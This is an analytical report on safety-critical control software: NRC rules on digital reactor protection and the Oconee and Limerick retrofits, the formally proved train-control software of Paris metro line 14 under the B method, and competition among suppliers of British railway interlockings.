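The NRC loosened its requirements in stages. In 2018 it clarified how operators could install digital equipment in less important safety systems without its prior approval, if an engineering assessment showed that failure was sufficiently unlikely. Replacing a whole reactor protection system still needed approval. In 2021 it revised Branch Technical Position 7-19, the guide its reviewers use for common-cause failure, to make the depth of analysis depend on the system's importance.

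The larger change came from a 2022 staff paper, SECY-22-0076, which the Commission approved with changes in 2023. Applicants can now use risk estimates to argue that a particular common-cause failure does not need a separate backup. The NRC revised Branch Technical Position 7-19 again in 2024 to put this into practice.

Suppose that an accident happens once in 100,000 years and the software fails in one out of 1,000 such accidents. The accident would then occur without automatic protection about once in 100 million years. NRC guidance treats an increase in the risk of core damage of less than one in a million per year as very small, so a backup for this accident would achieve little. But if a fault happens once in ten years, as in the Sizewell B example, the same software would leave the plant unprotected about once in 10,000 years. Unless something else prevented core damage, that would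 be a hundred times the NRC's threshold.

The calculation depends on a failure probability for the software, and the dispute began because nobody could measure one convincingly. An applicant can instead assume that the software always fails, but then, without credit for other equipment or for the operators, only accidents expected less than once in a million years would fall below the limit. The new policy therefore helps most with very rare accidents, for which an extra automatic system was hardest to justify.

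### Industrial safety certificates as evidence

Dedication remained laborious because each buyer had to examine how the supplier had developed its software. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.250, issued in October 2022, lets an operator rely on a certificate for that part of the work. The certificate must show that the device meets IEC 61508, a general standard for safety electronics that manufacturers already follow for customers in oil, gas and chemicals.

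IEC 61508 grades equipment by safety integrity level, as the railways do. For equipment that acts only in an emergency, level 3 corresponds to between one failure in 1,000 demands and one in 10,000. These rates apply only to random hardware faults. For software, the certifying company checks that the manufacturer used the methods prescribed for the level. Like DO-178C, the certificate therefore depends on the belief that a disciplined process produces reliable programs.

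The operator must establish that both the device and the company that certified it deserve trust. An accreditation body audits the certifying company, and NRC staff observed the American accreditation body's audits of the certifier exida over three cycles. The staff found that the auditors were good at checking whether exida followed its procedures but did not look deeply into its technical work. The auditors changed their checklist in response.

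The operator still has to test the device's physical and performance characteristics and read the certificate closely. For instance, a certificate for a valve actuator may cover opening and closing the valve but not holding it partly open. NRC staff also warned of counterfeit certificates.

Andy Nack, the main author of the industry guidance that the NRC endorsed, told the advisers that EPRI had compared certified failure rates with field experience. Equipment had failed less often than its certified rates, with one exception, which led to the discovery of a manufacturing problem. This is useful evidence, but manufacturers hire the certifiers. Nack also knew of no contract that requires users to report failures, so the true rates could be higher.

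There was less evidence about dedication itself. Another adviser, Dennis Bley, asked whether anyone had carefully compared dedicated parts with parts from Appendix B suppliers. Benner said he had seen no general weakness in the incident reports and called the process "a huge success", but he had no such comparison. Bley expected the data to be reassuring but still thought somebody should check, which was a fair request after more than forty years of dedication.

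A certificate does little to settle the dispute over common-cause failure. It is evidence that a device seldom fails, but four certified copies still share the same software and could all fail from the same fault.

British operators must do more of the examination themselves. ONR, the British regulator, expects two separate arguments for a "smart" device, such as a pressure transmitter that contains software. The first is about how well the manufacturer developed the device, which operators usually assess with EMPHASIS, a long questionnaire based on IEC 61508. The second comes from independent checks on the finished device, such as extra tests or analysis of its code. Operators can use a certificate to help answer the questionnaire, but not to replace it. Finnish operators set up a joint project, KELPO, to make it easier to use mass-produced industrial equipment, and concentrated on safety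 class 3, the country's lowest nuclear safety class.

### Oconee and Limerick

Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina was the first in the United States to replace its analogue protection systems with fully digital ones. Duke chose Teleperm XS, a system designed for nuclear use, so it did not have to dedicate an ordinary industrial product. Duke still withdrew its first application and added separate automatic systems to start emergency injection if the shared software failed.

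Other operators were slow to follow. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) presents the project at Limerick, Constellation's plant in Pennsylvania, as an attempt to "break this impasse". Limerick is using Westinghouse's Common Q system, which contains an industrial controller that went through commercial-grade dedication.

| | Oconee | Limerick |
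|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Three | Two |
| Scope | Reactor shutdown and the starting of emergency equipment | Four safety-related systems, other plant controls and the control rooms |
| Application | 2005, withdrawn; again in January 2008 | September 2022 |
| Approval | January 2010 | January 2026 |
| Installation | 2011 to 2013 | In phases, during refuelling outages |

NRC (2026) announced its approval of Limerick's digital retrofit on 5 January. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* called it the first large-scale upgrade to a digital safety system at an operating American plant, but Oconee had already made one. Constellation (2026) called the retrofit the first of its kind, which is easier to defend because the project covers both control and protection systems.

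Limerick's review took about 39 months, compared with 24 for Oconee's second application. Limerick's project was broader, and an applicant can lengthen a review by changing its design, so the difference doesn't show that the NRC had become slower, but it also gives little reason to think that approval had become quick.

Constellation puts the cost of the project at $167 million, or about $84 million per reactor. Reliable figures for Oconee are harder to find, so a cost comparison would mean little, but Limerick's costs suggest why an owner might hesitate. Constellation (2024) gives a possible saving of 8 to 12 full-time posts, although its figures are labelled illustrative. If each post cost $200,000 a year, the owner would save at most $2.4 million annually and need about 70 years to recover the $167 million, while the reactors' current licences run out in 2044 and 2049.

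Staff savings are therefore too small to justify the project, which has to pay for itself through fewer breakdowns, easier supply of parts and perhaps a longer plant life. One reactor at Limerick produces about 28,000 megawatt-hours a day. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, the new system would save about $1.1 million for each day of unplanned shutdown it prevented.

As of October 2026 the project is approved, but it is unclear how much of the new protection system is in service. Constellation (2026) announced in June that it had completed a $90 million refuelling outage at the plant. The site's vice president spoke of upgrades that would keep Unit 1 running for decades, but this does not establish that they included the digital protection system.

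Growing demand for electricity may now change the economics. Krishnan (2026), in *Google, Constellation Nuclear Deal Adds Capacity to Mid-Atlantic Grid*, reports that Constellation will spend more than $4.3 billion on 11 reactors under a 20-year agreement to sell power to Google. The work includes digital control systems, which run a plant but do not necessarily include the equipment that shuts it down.

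*Integrated Operations for Nuclear* (Hunton and Lawrie, 2024) reports that Vistra has given initial approval to upgrade 22 subsystems at its Comanche Peak plant in Texas, using one digital platform for safety functions and a separate one for everything else.

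## Proved train-control software on Paris metro line 14

In the late 1980s, around the time of the dispute over Darlington, engineers in Paris had to decide whether they could trust a computer to keep trains apart. Their system, SACEM, brakes trains automatically on line A of the RER, a suburban railway that crosses the city. It was meant to shorten the interval between trains from two and a half minutes to two, which allows 30 trains an hour instead of 24 (Dehbonei and Mejia, 1994, *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*). *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this saved hundreds of millions of dollars, because Paris no longer needed an additional line.

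SACEM's developers first checked the finished code with a method devised by the computer scientist Tony Hoare. For each routine, an engineer writes down what must be true before it runs and what should be true afterwards, then proves that the second statement will hold if the first does. If the second statement is incomplete, a faulty routine can pass, so the certification authorities asked for evidence that the statements were right. With help from Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had devised a mathematical notation called Z, engineers wrote a formal specification of the existing code and derived the statements again from that specification. Dehbonei and Mejia, of the manufacturer GEC-Alsthom, thought the new statements were more complete.

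Bonvoisin, who ran the reliability and safety division at the Paris transport operator RATP, explains in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2016) that trials on the railway revealed unsafe behaviour in SACEM after the normal validation tests were over. He adds that the proof work let engineers fix safety bugs the tests had missed. His conference slides of the same title (Bonvoisin, 2017) mention about 20 unsafe scenarios in more than 60,000 lines of code, all corrected before SACEM entered service in 1989.

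RATP decided to use proof from the start on its next big project, line 14. The line would have no drivers, so software alone would run and stop the trains and open the doors. Abrial had developed the B method, which covers writing a program as well as specifying it, but its only tools were a minimal set that GEC-Alsthom had built for its own use. In 1993 RATP began funding an industrial toolkit, Atelier B. According to *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software* (Valancogne, 2012), the French national railways and the transport research institute INRETS also invested heavily in making the method fit for industry. In 1995 RATP required its supplier, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens), to use B for line 14's train protection.

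### From a safety rule to a running program

Engineers using B start with an abstract model, which describes the system with a few variables and the operations that change them. They also state an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. In Dehbonei and Mejia's example, if a train is going faster than its permitted speed, the emergency brake must be on.

Take an invented line with ten track sections, numbered in the direction of travel, and two trains. Train A is in section a and train B in section b. The invariant is a ≠ b, meaning that the trains are never in the same section. One operation moves train A forward, so that a becomes a + 1. (The end of the line needs its own rule, left out here.)

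The software tool works out the proof obligations, the statements that someone must prove, from this model. The first is that the move preserves the invariant, meaning that if a ≠ b before the move, then a + 1 ≠ b after it. This fails when A is in section 2 and B is in section 3, because the move puts both in section 3. The engineers have to correct the model by allowing A to move only if a + 1 ≠ b. The obligation is then easy to prove. Train B needs the same condition with a and b swapped.

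In the next step, refinement, engineers replace the abstract model with one closer to a program. Suppose the computer keeps a table that marks each section as free or occupied. If section a + 1 is marked free, the computer marks it occupied, marks section a free and lets train A move. A second invariant connects the table to the abstract model by requiring that a section be marked occupied exactly when a train is in it.

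Refinement creates two more obligations. The first is that the program never allows a move that the abstract model forbids, which holds because a section marked free cannot contain train B. The second is that the table is still correct after the move. Proving this requires the original invariant, because if both trains could be in section a, marking it free would hide train B.

Refinement continues until the model uses only simple data and instructions, which a tool translates into a programming language such as Ada. Dehbonei and Mejia's programs, for example, couldn't use floating-point numbers or allocate more memory while running. Abrial writes in *Formal Methods* that each proved program on line 14 ran as a single uninterrupted task, repeated every 350 milliseconds.

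Proofs in B, like the avionics proofs, cover every case. Testers could not check every case on a real line, because 17 trains on 100 sections can be arranged in more than six billion billion ways.

### What the line 14 proofs achieved

Line 14 opened in October 1998. Abrial compares its proved software with that of a later project, the driverless shuttle at Roissy airport.

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
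|---|---|---|
| Lines of B models | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada code | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proofs | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Time for those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

On line 14, the tool proved all but about 2,250 obligations automatically. The times in the last row are calculated from Abrial's assumption that one person completes 15 proofs a day. They exclude the time spent writing the models, so the seven months are not comparable with the 35 person-years that the Darlington inspection took. Sources also differ on the amount of code, and RATP's slides give 150,000 lines of Ada for line 14.

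Abrial credits the shuttle's lower figures partly to a tool that automated some of the refinement. But the share of manual proofs has not fallen steadily since. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical on-board program with 23,000 obligations, 17 per cent of which had to be proved manually. At Abrial's rate, that is about a year's work. Engineers on that project also added 3,000 mathematical rules to the prover, and a false rule could let it prove something untrue. Another prover confirmed 85 per cent of the rules, and people had to write proofs of the rest for an outsider to check.

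Lecomte and colleagues report that nobody found a bug in line 14's proved software after the proofs were complete, either in later tests or in operation. This is more persuasive than the SACEM result, where the proof came after the tests and so could find only what they had missed. However, neither Lecomte and colleagues nor Abrial counts the mistakes engineers corrected while proving the software, so it is hard to tell how good it would have been without the proofs.

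All these reports come from people with a stake in the method. Abrial invented it, Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which sells Atelier B, and RATP paid for the toolkit and insisted on its use. RATP's account is probably the most credible, since it would have had to deal with any failures. Bonvoisin said in 2016 that the software had never needed modification. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) claims that software "initially developed" with B still protects the line, but this wording does not rule out later changes.

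Line 14's operating record is too short to show that its software is safe enough. If 17 trains ran 18 hours a day from 1998 to 2016, they accumulated about two million hours. If there were no dangerous failures in that time, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 670,000 hours. The two strictest railway integrity levels require rates between one in ten million and one in a billion hours, so confidence in line 14 has to come mainly from the proofs.

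### What the proofs did not cover

Only about a third of line 14's software, the safety-critical part, was written in B. The proofs also assume that the specification is right. In the two-train example, a real train crossing from section 2 to section 3 is in both for a few seconds. The program marks section 2 free too early, so even with every proof valid, another train could enter it and hit the back of the first.

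Getting the specification right has been difficult in real projects. The requirements for the Roissy shuttle came from an older shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport, and Abrial says that adapting them caused problems that surfaced only during modelling. For Alstom's train-control product Urbalis 400, according to ter Beek and colleagues, B ensured that the software matched its specification but could not show that its algorithms would keep trains safe. Engineers therefore built further models in Event-B, an extension of B that can describe the trains, equipment and staff procedures as well as the software. These models depend on assumptions about the railway itself, such as how well a train brakes, which someone still has to check.

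A proof about a program also cannot stop a processor from failing. Lecomte and colleagues point out that software alone, however thoroughly proved, cannot meet the strictest integrity level. CLEARSY's hardware platform translates each program in two ways and runs both versions on each of two processors. If any of the four results differs, the faulty processor restarts. Comparing the results also protects against some translation errors.

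On line 14, proofs replaced the tests of individual routines, but engineers still tested the whole system. Skipping the routine tests requires a trusted translator from the proved program to the code that runs. In a trial of platform doors at three stations on line 13, engineers had to enter the program through the controller's graphical interface, so they tested it in the usual way. Lecomte (2007) reports in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that the door system handled about 96,000 trains in eight months without a fault.

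Configuration data is another gap. The same train-control program can serve many lines because each line has its own data on track layout, gradients and speed limits, and an error in that data can be as dangerous as one in the program. In December 2019, according to Ter Beek and colleagues, a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed a switch at La Milesse at 165 km/h. The limit was 100 km/h, but the signalling system displayed 170. Investigators traced the incorrect display to a data error that the checks had not caught.

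People used to spend more than six months checking such data for a metro line, comparing perhaps 100,000 items against 1,000 rules. Engineers can now write the rules in B's mathematical language, and a computer checks all the data in minutes. In one early trial, Siemens deliberately put three errors into a set of data, and the tool found those three and another that Siemens had not planted.

### EN 50128 and EN 50716

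No safety standard required RATP to use B. RATP imposed the method six years before the first edition of EN 50128, the European standard for railway control software, came into force in 2001.

EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods for software at safety integrity levels 3 and 4, the two strictest. But Bonvoisin explains that suppliers could rely entirely on testing. Ter Beek and colleagues call formal methods "mandatory" in one passage and strongly recommended elsewhere. The second description fits what happened in Paris.

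EN 50716, published in 2023, combines EN 50128 with a separate standard for software on trains. EN 50128 remains in use until countries across Europe have adopted the new standard. According to ter Beek and colleagues, EN 50716 strongly recommends formal proof at all four integrity levels, which they regard as a decisive shift. That seems optimistic, because suppliers at the strictest levels had been given a similar recommendation for more than twenty years and many continued to rely on testing. Extending it to less critical software may not change much.

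### Proving other companies' software

When RATP began renewing its other lines in the early 2000s, it found that the recommendation could achieve little. Only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used B, and European law required competition for public contracts, so RATP could not require B. Its tenders instead asked for B or another method with "an equivalent proving capacity", which the bidder had to demonstrate.

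Several suppliers offered software written with SCADE or Petri nets, which represent programs as diagrams with precise meanings. Tools can check these diagrams for certain errors and generate code from them, but neither step proves that the program is safe. RATP therefore looked for a way to prove the software safe after it was written.

It developed a toolkit called Prover Certifier with the Swedish company Prover Technology. A translator turns the finished program into a mathematical model, so the supplier can keep its usual way of working. Engineers add the safety requirements and their assumptions about the railway. The tool tries to show that each requirement holds at the start and that, if it has held for the last few cycles, it must hold in the next one. If a requirement can fail, the tool can produce a counterexample, a sequence of inputs that leads to the unsafe state.

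RATP first gave the toolkit to suppliers. From 2010 it also used the technique itself, under the name PERF, to assess suppliers' software independently.

| Equipment | How the supplier wrote the software | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| Line 14 train protection | B | Matra, during development |
| Line 3 trackside controller | SCADE | Ansaldo, afterwards |
| Interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12 | Petri nets | Thales, afterwards |
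| Line 5 on-board controller and line 13 train control | SCADE | RATP, as an independent check |

Bonvoisin says that every time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that the supplier's own validation had missed. The first use on a project cost about as much as a conventional assessment. Later changes were much cheaper to check because RATP could rerun the same proofs, and replacing validation tests with proof cut the total validation work by roughly a quarter. These are RATP's own estimates, but an operator has little reason to exaggerate the number of unsafe bugs in its trains.

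RATP had also considered B for interlockings, which prevent signals and points from being set for conflicting train movements. It rejected B partly because the language was too unlike anything signalling engineers knew. It also said that no supplier had developed a computerized interlocking in B, although Dehbonei and Mejia had described a small one of about 3,000 lines in 1994.

The computerized interlockings that RATP did buy used ordinary commercial computers that would last no more than 20 years, and only one supplier could maintain them. RATP then began developing a new generation of relay interlockings with modern relays and formal proofs of the circuit diagrams, which gives its engineers the benefits of proof without using software for the interlocking.

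### How far the methods had spread by 2026

B has been a commercial success in metros. Leuschel notes in *Programming in B* (2024) that Siemens adapted the line 14 system for other cities and for line 4 in Paris. Lecomte and colleagues report that Alstom's Urbalis 400 is used on more than 100 metro lines and has a quarter of the market for radio-based train control. In *Two decades of industrial exploitation of the B formal method* (2022), CLEARSY claims that B guarantees emergency braking on over 30 per cent of the world's automatic metros. That is a vendor's figure, but B would be unusually successful for a formal method even if the true share were much lower.

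Much of this success comes from reuse. Alstom and Siemens each sell a standard product and keep as many of the old models as they can, so the number of metros using B is much larger than the number of companies that have learned it.

Techniques for checking finished work have reached more companies. Ter Beek and colleagues say that Alstom, Siemens, RATP and the French national railways routinely apply model checking, an automatic search of a system's possible states, to interlockings. Railways in Sweden, Norway, Britain and New York have used similar tools. Formal checking of configuration data has become standard practice in railway projects.

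Ter Beek and colleagues find that industrial use of B to write software has recently declined outside railways. Lecomte and colleagues say that, in their experience, companies adopt formal methods only if a standard or a customer requires them, or if they make a task about ten times faster. In railways, RATP required them as a customer, and they make data checking that much faster. For smart cards, a standard required formal methods for certification at the higher security levels, but a later edition raised the level at which they became mandatory, which reduced the need for them.

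An experiment with the chipmaker STMicroelectronics had none of these advantages. CLEARSY used B to produce chip designs, which passed their tests and needed about as many components as handmade ones. But engineers had to describe each chip dozens of times in increasing detail, and one design took 190 attempts. The work occupied CLEARSY's best people, and there was no market for the method.

People disagree about whether a lack of skills is still a problem. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that RATP had found it hard to hire specialists until the mid-2000s, but that universities now taught the subject and specialist firms could help. However, a European survey of the signalling industry, part of a project that ran from 2017 to 2021, found that the main obstacle was the time needed to learn formal methods. Both may be right, because RATP has steady work for its specialists, while a company with one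 suitable project every few years has to train people and then find them other work.

Better tools reduce the need for experts, and some companies are trying AI to help with proofs, but good tools are expensive too. CLEARSY says Atelier B has taken more than 100 person-years to develop. B also changes how a company works, because engineers must think abstractly and finish most of the reasoning before there is a program to run. Each new type of hardware may also need its own code generator. Model checking and data checking can be added to an existing process, which probably explains why they have spread more easily.

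There is little evidence on cost. Siemens concluded that B cost less overall than conventional development on New York's Canarsie line, but Siemens was the supplier. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one proper cost-benefit analysis of formal methods in railways, for a system that hands trains over from one radio control centre to the next. It estimated the benefits at five times the cost to the companies that manage the tracks. The largest benefit was time saved for passengers, which a track company may value but cannot easily turn into income.

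Most published accounts are also by people whose projects worked. *Formal Methods in Railways* (2021), Ferrari and ter Beek's survey of 328 papers, found 79 on industrial applications, and 58 per cent of those relied on experience reports. Ter Beek and colleagues know of no published account of a substantial failure, but they suspect that such failures have occurred because of the number of abandoned pilot projects.

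They have also seen formal methods disappear when large signalling companies bought smaller ones and imposed a single way of developing software. This comes from their own dealings with industry, not from published data. Formal methods also declined at IBM's Hursley laboratory in England, which used Z in the 1980s. *The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK* (2020) attributes that decline mainly to some supporters moving to other jobs and less enthusiastic managers taking over the choice of methods.

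## Railway interlockings and supplier concentration in Britain

The Paris operator RATP bought computerized interlockings that only one supplier could maintain. Network Rail, which owns and runs Britain's main-line railway, has a similar problem on a national scale, because two companies and their predecessors made nearly all its electronic interlockings. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR) regulates the railway's safety and spending and can enforce competition law. Its *Signalling market study* (2021) examines what Network Rail's dependence on the two companies costs and why other suppliers find it hard to enter the market.

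The two companies are Siemens and Alstom, and ORR became interested after they tried to merge. The European Commission blocked the merger in February 2019, and its concerns included the effect on competition in Britain. Network Rail was then spending £800–900 million a year on signalling, more than a tenth of its total costs.

### How two companies came to control Solid State Interlocking

In the 1980s British Rail, the state railway, developed Solid State Interlocking (SSI) with two manufacturers, Westinghouse and GEC-General Signal. SSI was the first generation of electronic interlocking on the network.

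When the government privatized British Rail, the right to develop and sell SSI passed to the two manufacturers' successors, GEC-Alsthom and Invensys. No other company may make an interlocking based on the original design. Alstom inherited GEC-Alsthom's rights, and its current version is called Smartlock. Siemens acquired Invensys's rights when it bought that company's rail business, and its current version is called Westlock.

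Other companies could still offer their own designs, and a few did. Siemens installed one at Bournemouth in 2002, before it owned any rights to SSI. In 2004 the engineering company Atkins installed an interlocking near Manchester made by Ansaldo, which is now part of Hitachi. Hitachi installed one in Yorkshire in 2018. In 2019 Atkins introduced an American design at Feltham, west of London, but Alstom owns that design and licenses it to Atkins. None of these products has spread beyond a handful of projects.

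Siemens, Alstom and their predecessors made 97 per cent of the interlockings installed since 1990, according to ORR's summary (98 per cent in a later chapter). The count leaves out mechanical and relay interlockings, many of which are still in use.

The two firms' share of spending on major signalling projects rose from about 70 per cent to a projected 90 per cent in 2019–2024. ORR's summary dates the lower figure to 1999–2004, but the main text places it in 2004–2009. The projection assumes that each region's chosen supplier gets all of that region's work. It also omits a large East Coast main line contract won by Siemens, which would have raised the share.

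Even the earlier 70 per cent understates how much Network Rail relied on SSI. Most of the rest went to Atkins, which was then an integrator, a company that designs and installs a signalling system around someone else's interlocking. Some of that money therefore went on to the owners of SSI.

Integrators have since almost stopped competing for the largest projects. When Network Rail chose its main suppliers in 2012, companies without their own interlocking made 25 of the 56 bids and won two. In the next competition, in 2020, they made one of the 21 bids, and it failed. Network Rail had obliged the winners to supply interlockings to rivals, but ORR found no successful major-contract bid that relied on this obligation.

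### What Network Rail paid

Network Rail measures the size of a signalling project in signalling equivalent units, which depend mainly on how many signals, points and similar items the project installs or renews. In 2014–2019 it paid about £412,000 per unit for conventional signalling, 77 per cent more after inflation than the £232,000 it paid in the previous five years. Its long-term target is £190,000.

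The target is for digital signalling, which sends instructions by radio to a screen in the driver's cab and needs less equipment beside the track. The target excludes onboard equipment, which Network Rail expected to cost £50,000–60,000 per train. So the gap between £412,000 and £190,000 does not measure how much the suppliers were overcharging.

The £412,000 also includes Network Rail's own costs, which can reach 40 per cent of a project's initial cost. At that share, they would be about £165,000 per unit. If that did not change, suppliers would have to charge only £25,000 per unit to meet the target. More competition could help, but Network Rail would also have to cut its own costs sharply. ORR acknowledged that larger projects and new technology might explain some of the price rise.

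Better evidence on competition comes from projects in 2014–2019. Network Rail gave most of them directly to suppliers it had already chosen for each region, but put some out to tender. ORR hired the consultancy Nichols to compare the two groups.

| Measure | Directly awarded | Tendered |
|---|---|---|
| Final price against budget, all projects | 31% over (75 contracts) | 4% under (22 contracts) |
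| The same, without control-system projects | 33% over (64) | 9% over (15) |
| Price per unit, full resignalling | £300,000 (28) | £226,000 (11) |
| The same, without outliers | £297,000 (21) | £289,000 (6) |

Tendered projects were cheaper on every measure, but by very different amounts. ORR prints the gap in the third row as 32 per cent, although £226,000 is only about 25 per cent less than £300,000. Without the projects that Network Rail identified as outliers, the gap shrinks to 3 per cent. The five excluded tendered projects must have averaged about £150,000 per unit, so the result depends heavily on whether they were genuinely cheaper or just unusual work.

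The comparison with budgets is more convincing, because a gap of 24 percentage points remains even without the control-system projects. But Network Rail did not choose at random which projects to tender. It sometimes tendered a project because it disliked its regular supplier's quote, and such projects may differ from the others in ways the averages don't show. ORR also warned against concluding that Network Rail should tender everything, since tendering takes time and money and suppliers need some certainty about future work.

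Network Rail's supplier ratings showed no sign that concentration had led to poor service. Signalling suppliers averaged 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.02 for suppliers on its other large projects.

### What a new supplier would have to sell

Suppliers told ORR that adapting an existing interlocking for Britain costs about £15–20 million and typically takes three to five years. ORR had seen evidence of it taking up to ten years.

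A supplier that invests £20 million and earns a 10 per cent margin on its sales must win £200 million of work to recover that money. To do that, it would have to become one of Network Rail's main suppliers or win several separate projects. ORR called this a simplified calculation and thought a 10 per cent margin was unusually high for a newcomer. At 5 per cent, the supplier would need £400 million of work.

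The calculation also leaves out the cost of waiting. If the company spent all £20 million at the start and wanted a return of 8 per cent a year, it would need about £27 million back after four years. At a 10 per cent margin, that would take £272 million of work.

Then there is the risk that the work never appears. Network Rail's budgets are fixed for five years at a time and it cannot borrow to cover overruns, so when projects cost more than expected it does fewer of them. Between 2006–07 and 2020–21, 55 per cent of the signalling work it had planned never reached the market. A supplier that expected the same to happen again would have to be promised this much planned work to recover £20 million:

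| Margin | Work needed | Planned work needed if 45% goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £200 million | £444 million |
| 5% | £400 million | £889 million |

Siemens and Alstom have already paid to develop their interlockings and can spread the cost of improvements over a large share of the market. A newcomer, like a low-volume maker of light-aircraft instruments, has to spread its development costs over only a few sales.

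### How much of this is due to certification

Interlockings have to meet strict safety standards, and Network Rail must also accept each new product before it can go into general use. The supplier first needs a sponsor inside Network Rail, usually a regional manager responsible for the condition of the equipment. The sponsor makes the business case, obtains the manufacturer's evidence and arranges a trial on the railway. They must also find the money for the trial, including the cost of removing the equipment if it fails.

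Network Rail's approval process combines a safety check with a purchasing decision. A regional manager has little reason to be the first to try a new interlocking, because any early faults will delay trains and count against the region's performance. Network Rail defended the need for a sponsor by saying that it should assess only products it has a use for, which is reasonable. But a safe product can fail to obtain approval because nobody in the organization wants to sponsor it.

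The £15–20 million also pays for work other than proving safety. Network Rail said that two interlockings designed for other European markets "easily met the safety requirements" but needed considerable redesign to follow British signalling principles, the national rules for how signals and routes must behave. ORR does not break down the cost. If half of a £20 million investment went on safety approval, then even if approval were abolished, a newcomer would still need £100 million of work at a 10 per cent margin to recover the other £10 million.

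New equipment must also work with existing equipment. Where a resignalled area borders one that uses another supplier's system, engineers have to make the two systems exchange information. ORR found that these boundaries had raised the cost of some projects and that suppliers had withdrawn from one major tender partly because of them, but it did not find clear evidence that they often deterred bidders.

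Staffing is another constraint, because signalling engineers must keep up a separate competency for each product they maintain, through training or regular use, and they were already struggling to keep up enough competencies. A third or fourth type of interlocking would also mean more spare parts and another supplier. Regional managers therefore tended to prefer the products they already had, and some tender documents required a particular company's product by name. This practice especially worried ORR because it made real competition impossible.

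The market for control systems, the workstations from which signallers set routes, suggests that approval alone doesn't decide who supplies the railway. Control systems must go through the same acceptance process as interlockings. A single company, now called Resonate, acquired the rights to British Rail's control system and made every such system installed in the 1990s. By 2020, Siemens and Alstom together accounted for 54 per cent of the installed systems. The need for approval therefore did not protect Resonate from competition, although its successful rivals already knew the British railway and made the interlockings to which control systems connect.

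In its latest competition for smaller signalling projects, Network Rail allowed each supplier to win only one region. Companies without their own interlocking won four of the six regions. They could use interlockings that Network Rail had already accepted, so they did not have to pay for approval of a new one. The one-region limit was a purchasing rule, and changing it required no change to safety standards.

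Suppliers needed approval both before and after the price per unit rose by 77 per cent, and ORR's European counterparts said that approval took about as long in their countries. Yet many people in the industry believed that signalling costs elsewhere in Europe had been falling. If they were right, approval is a poor explanation for the rise in Britain.

Certification still makes the other barriers higher. It takes time and can put a project's deadline at risk, so Network Rail has sometimes favoured bids that offered an already approved product. It also requires a supplier to spend much of its money before it has sold anything, which makes uncertain orders riskier. If Network Rail could guarantee a newcomer £200 million of work, the same approval process would be much less of a deterrent.

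ORR thought it had legal grounds to refer the market to the Competition and Markets Authority, which can order companies to sell businesses or give rivals access to their technology. It decided against a referral because it saw no quick fix for problems that went back to privatization, and because forcing access to SSI would have been complicated and might have discouraged investment. Instead, it asked Network Rail to change how it buys signalling.

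### The £4 billion framework and its first results

ORR's *Signalling Market Study* (2022) reports that Network Rail agreed to repay part of suppliers' development costs. ORR's *Signalling Market Study* (2023) describes another change, a new framework agreement under which Network Rail chooses a group of suppliers in advance and then gives them projects. Each supplier would receive a set percentage of the work, with more for the highest-scoring bidders, and could compete for additional projects.

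Network Rail would use its "best endeavours" to keep to the percentages, but the contracts would not guarantee them. Even a guaranteed percentage would not protect a supplier if the total volume of work shrank. ORR accepted the arrangement as reasonable because Network Rail's own funding was uncertain. ORR was less satisfied with progress on regional managers' incentives, because Network Rail had not yet found a way to stop early problems with new equipment from counting against the managers.

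Network Rail (2024) announced the winners of the ten-year, £4 billion framework in April 2024. Of that sum, £3 billion is for digital signalling.

| Part of the framework | Value | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional signalling | £1 billion | Alstom, AtkinsRéalis, Hitachi, Siemens |
| Digital signalling | £3 billion | Alstom; AtkinsRéalis with CAF; Siemens; Thales with VolkerRail |

Network Rail said that the framework had brought two new suppliers into the market. This is an improvement on the previous agreement for major projects, under which Siemens and Alstom won four of the five regions. However, the list of suppliers who may receive work doesn't show how much each will get. Mergers can also reduce the number of independent suppliers. Alstom bought Bombardier's rail business in January 2021, and later that year Hitachi announced plans to buy Thales's.

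Digital signalling gives newcomers a better chance because Network Rail will eventually replace much of the old equipment. All suppliers must follow the European Train Control System specifications, which are meant to let different companies' products work together. In 2021 ORR warned that suppliers would still control some connections between their products unless the industry also adopted open standards for those connections. By 2023 ORR was confident that the European specifications would largely solve the problem. The earlier warning seems safer to rely on, because new digital systems will have to connect to old interlockings for many years.

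The promised work has been slow to arrive. Network Rail's *Our delivery plan for Digital Signalling* (2026) cuts planned spending on digital signalling renewals in 2024–2029 from £545 million to £257 million. The cut is worse for a new supplier than the total suggests, because £236 million of what remains is for the Eastern region, where Siemens already had the main contract for the East Coast line. Planned spending in all the other regions together has fallen from £312 million to £21 million.

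Most of that fall comes from the West Coast main line, where Network Rail postponed digital signalling. It now plans to spend about £200 million there preparing for it and keeping the existing equipment going. American reactor operators made a similar choice when they kept repairing their analogue systems, though Network Rail's reasons include high inflation and a shortage of money.

The framework lasts until 2034, so suppliers may still recover their investment from later projects. Network Rail has also given all four digital suppliers contracts for development and early planning work, partly to reduce the effect of the delays. In January 2026 a transport minister told Parliament that the digital development contracts should be complete in the 2027–28 financial year (Parallel Parliament, *Railway Signals*, 2026). Network Rail expects the final products before the end of March 2029.

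Siemens has gained experience on the East Coast programme that its rivals lack. In May 2025 the Northern City Line, which is part of the programme, became Britain's first commuter main line to run without lineside signals. Network Rail may require every supplier to make changes that are being identified during the programme. This could save the other suppliers from repeating mistakes, but a company may also pay to develop a product and then have to alter it before its first sale.

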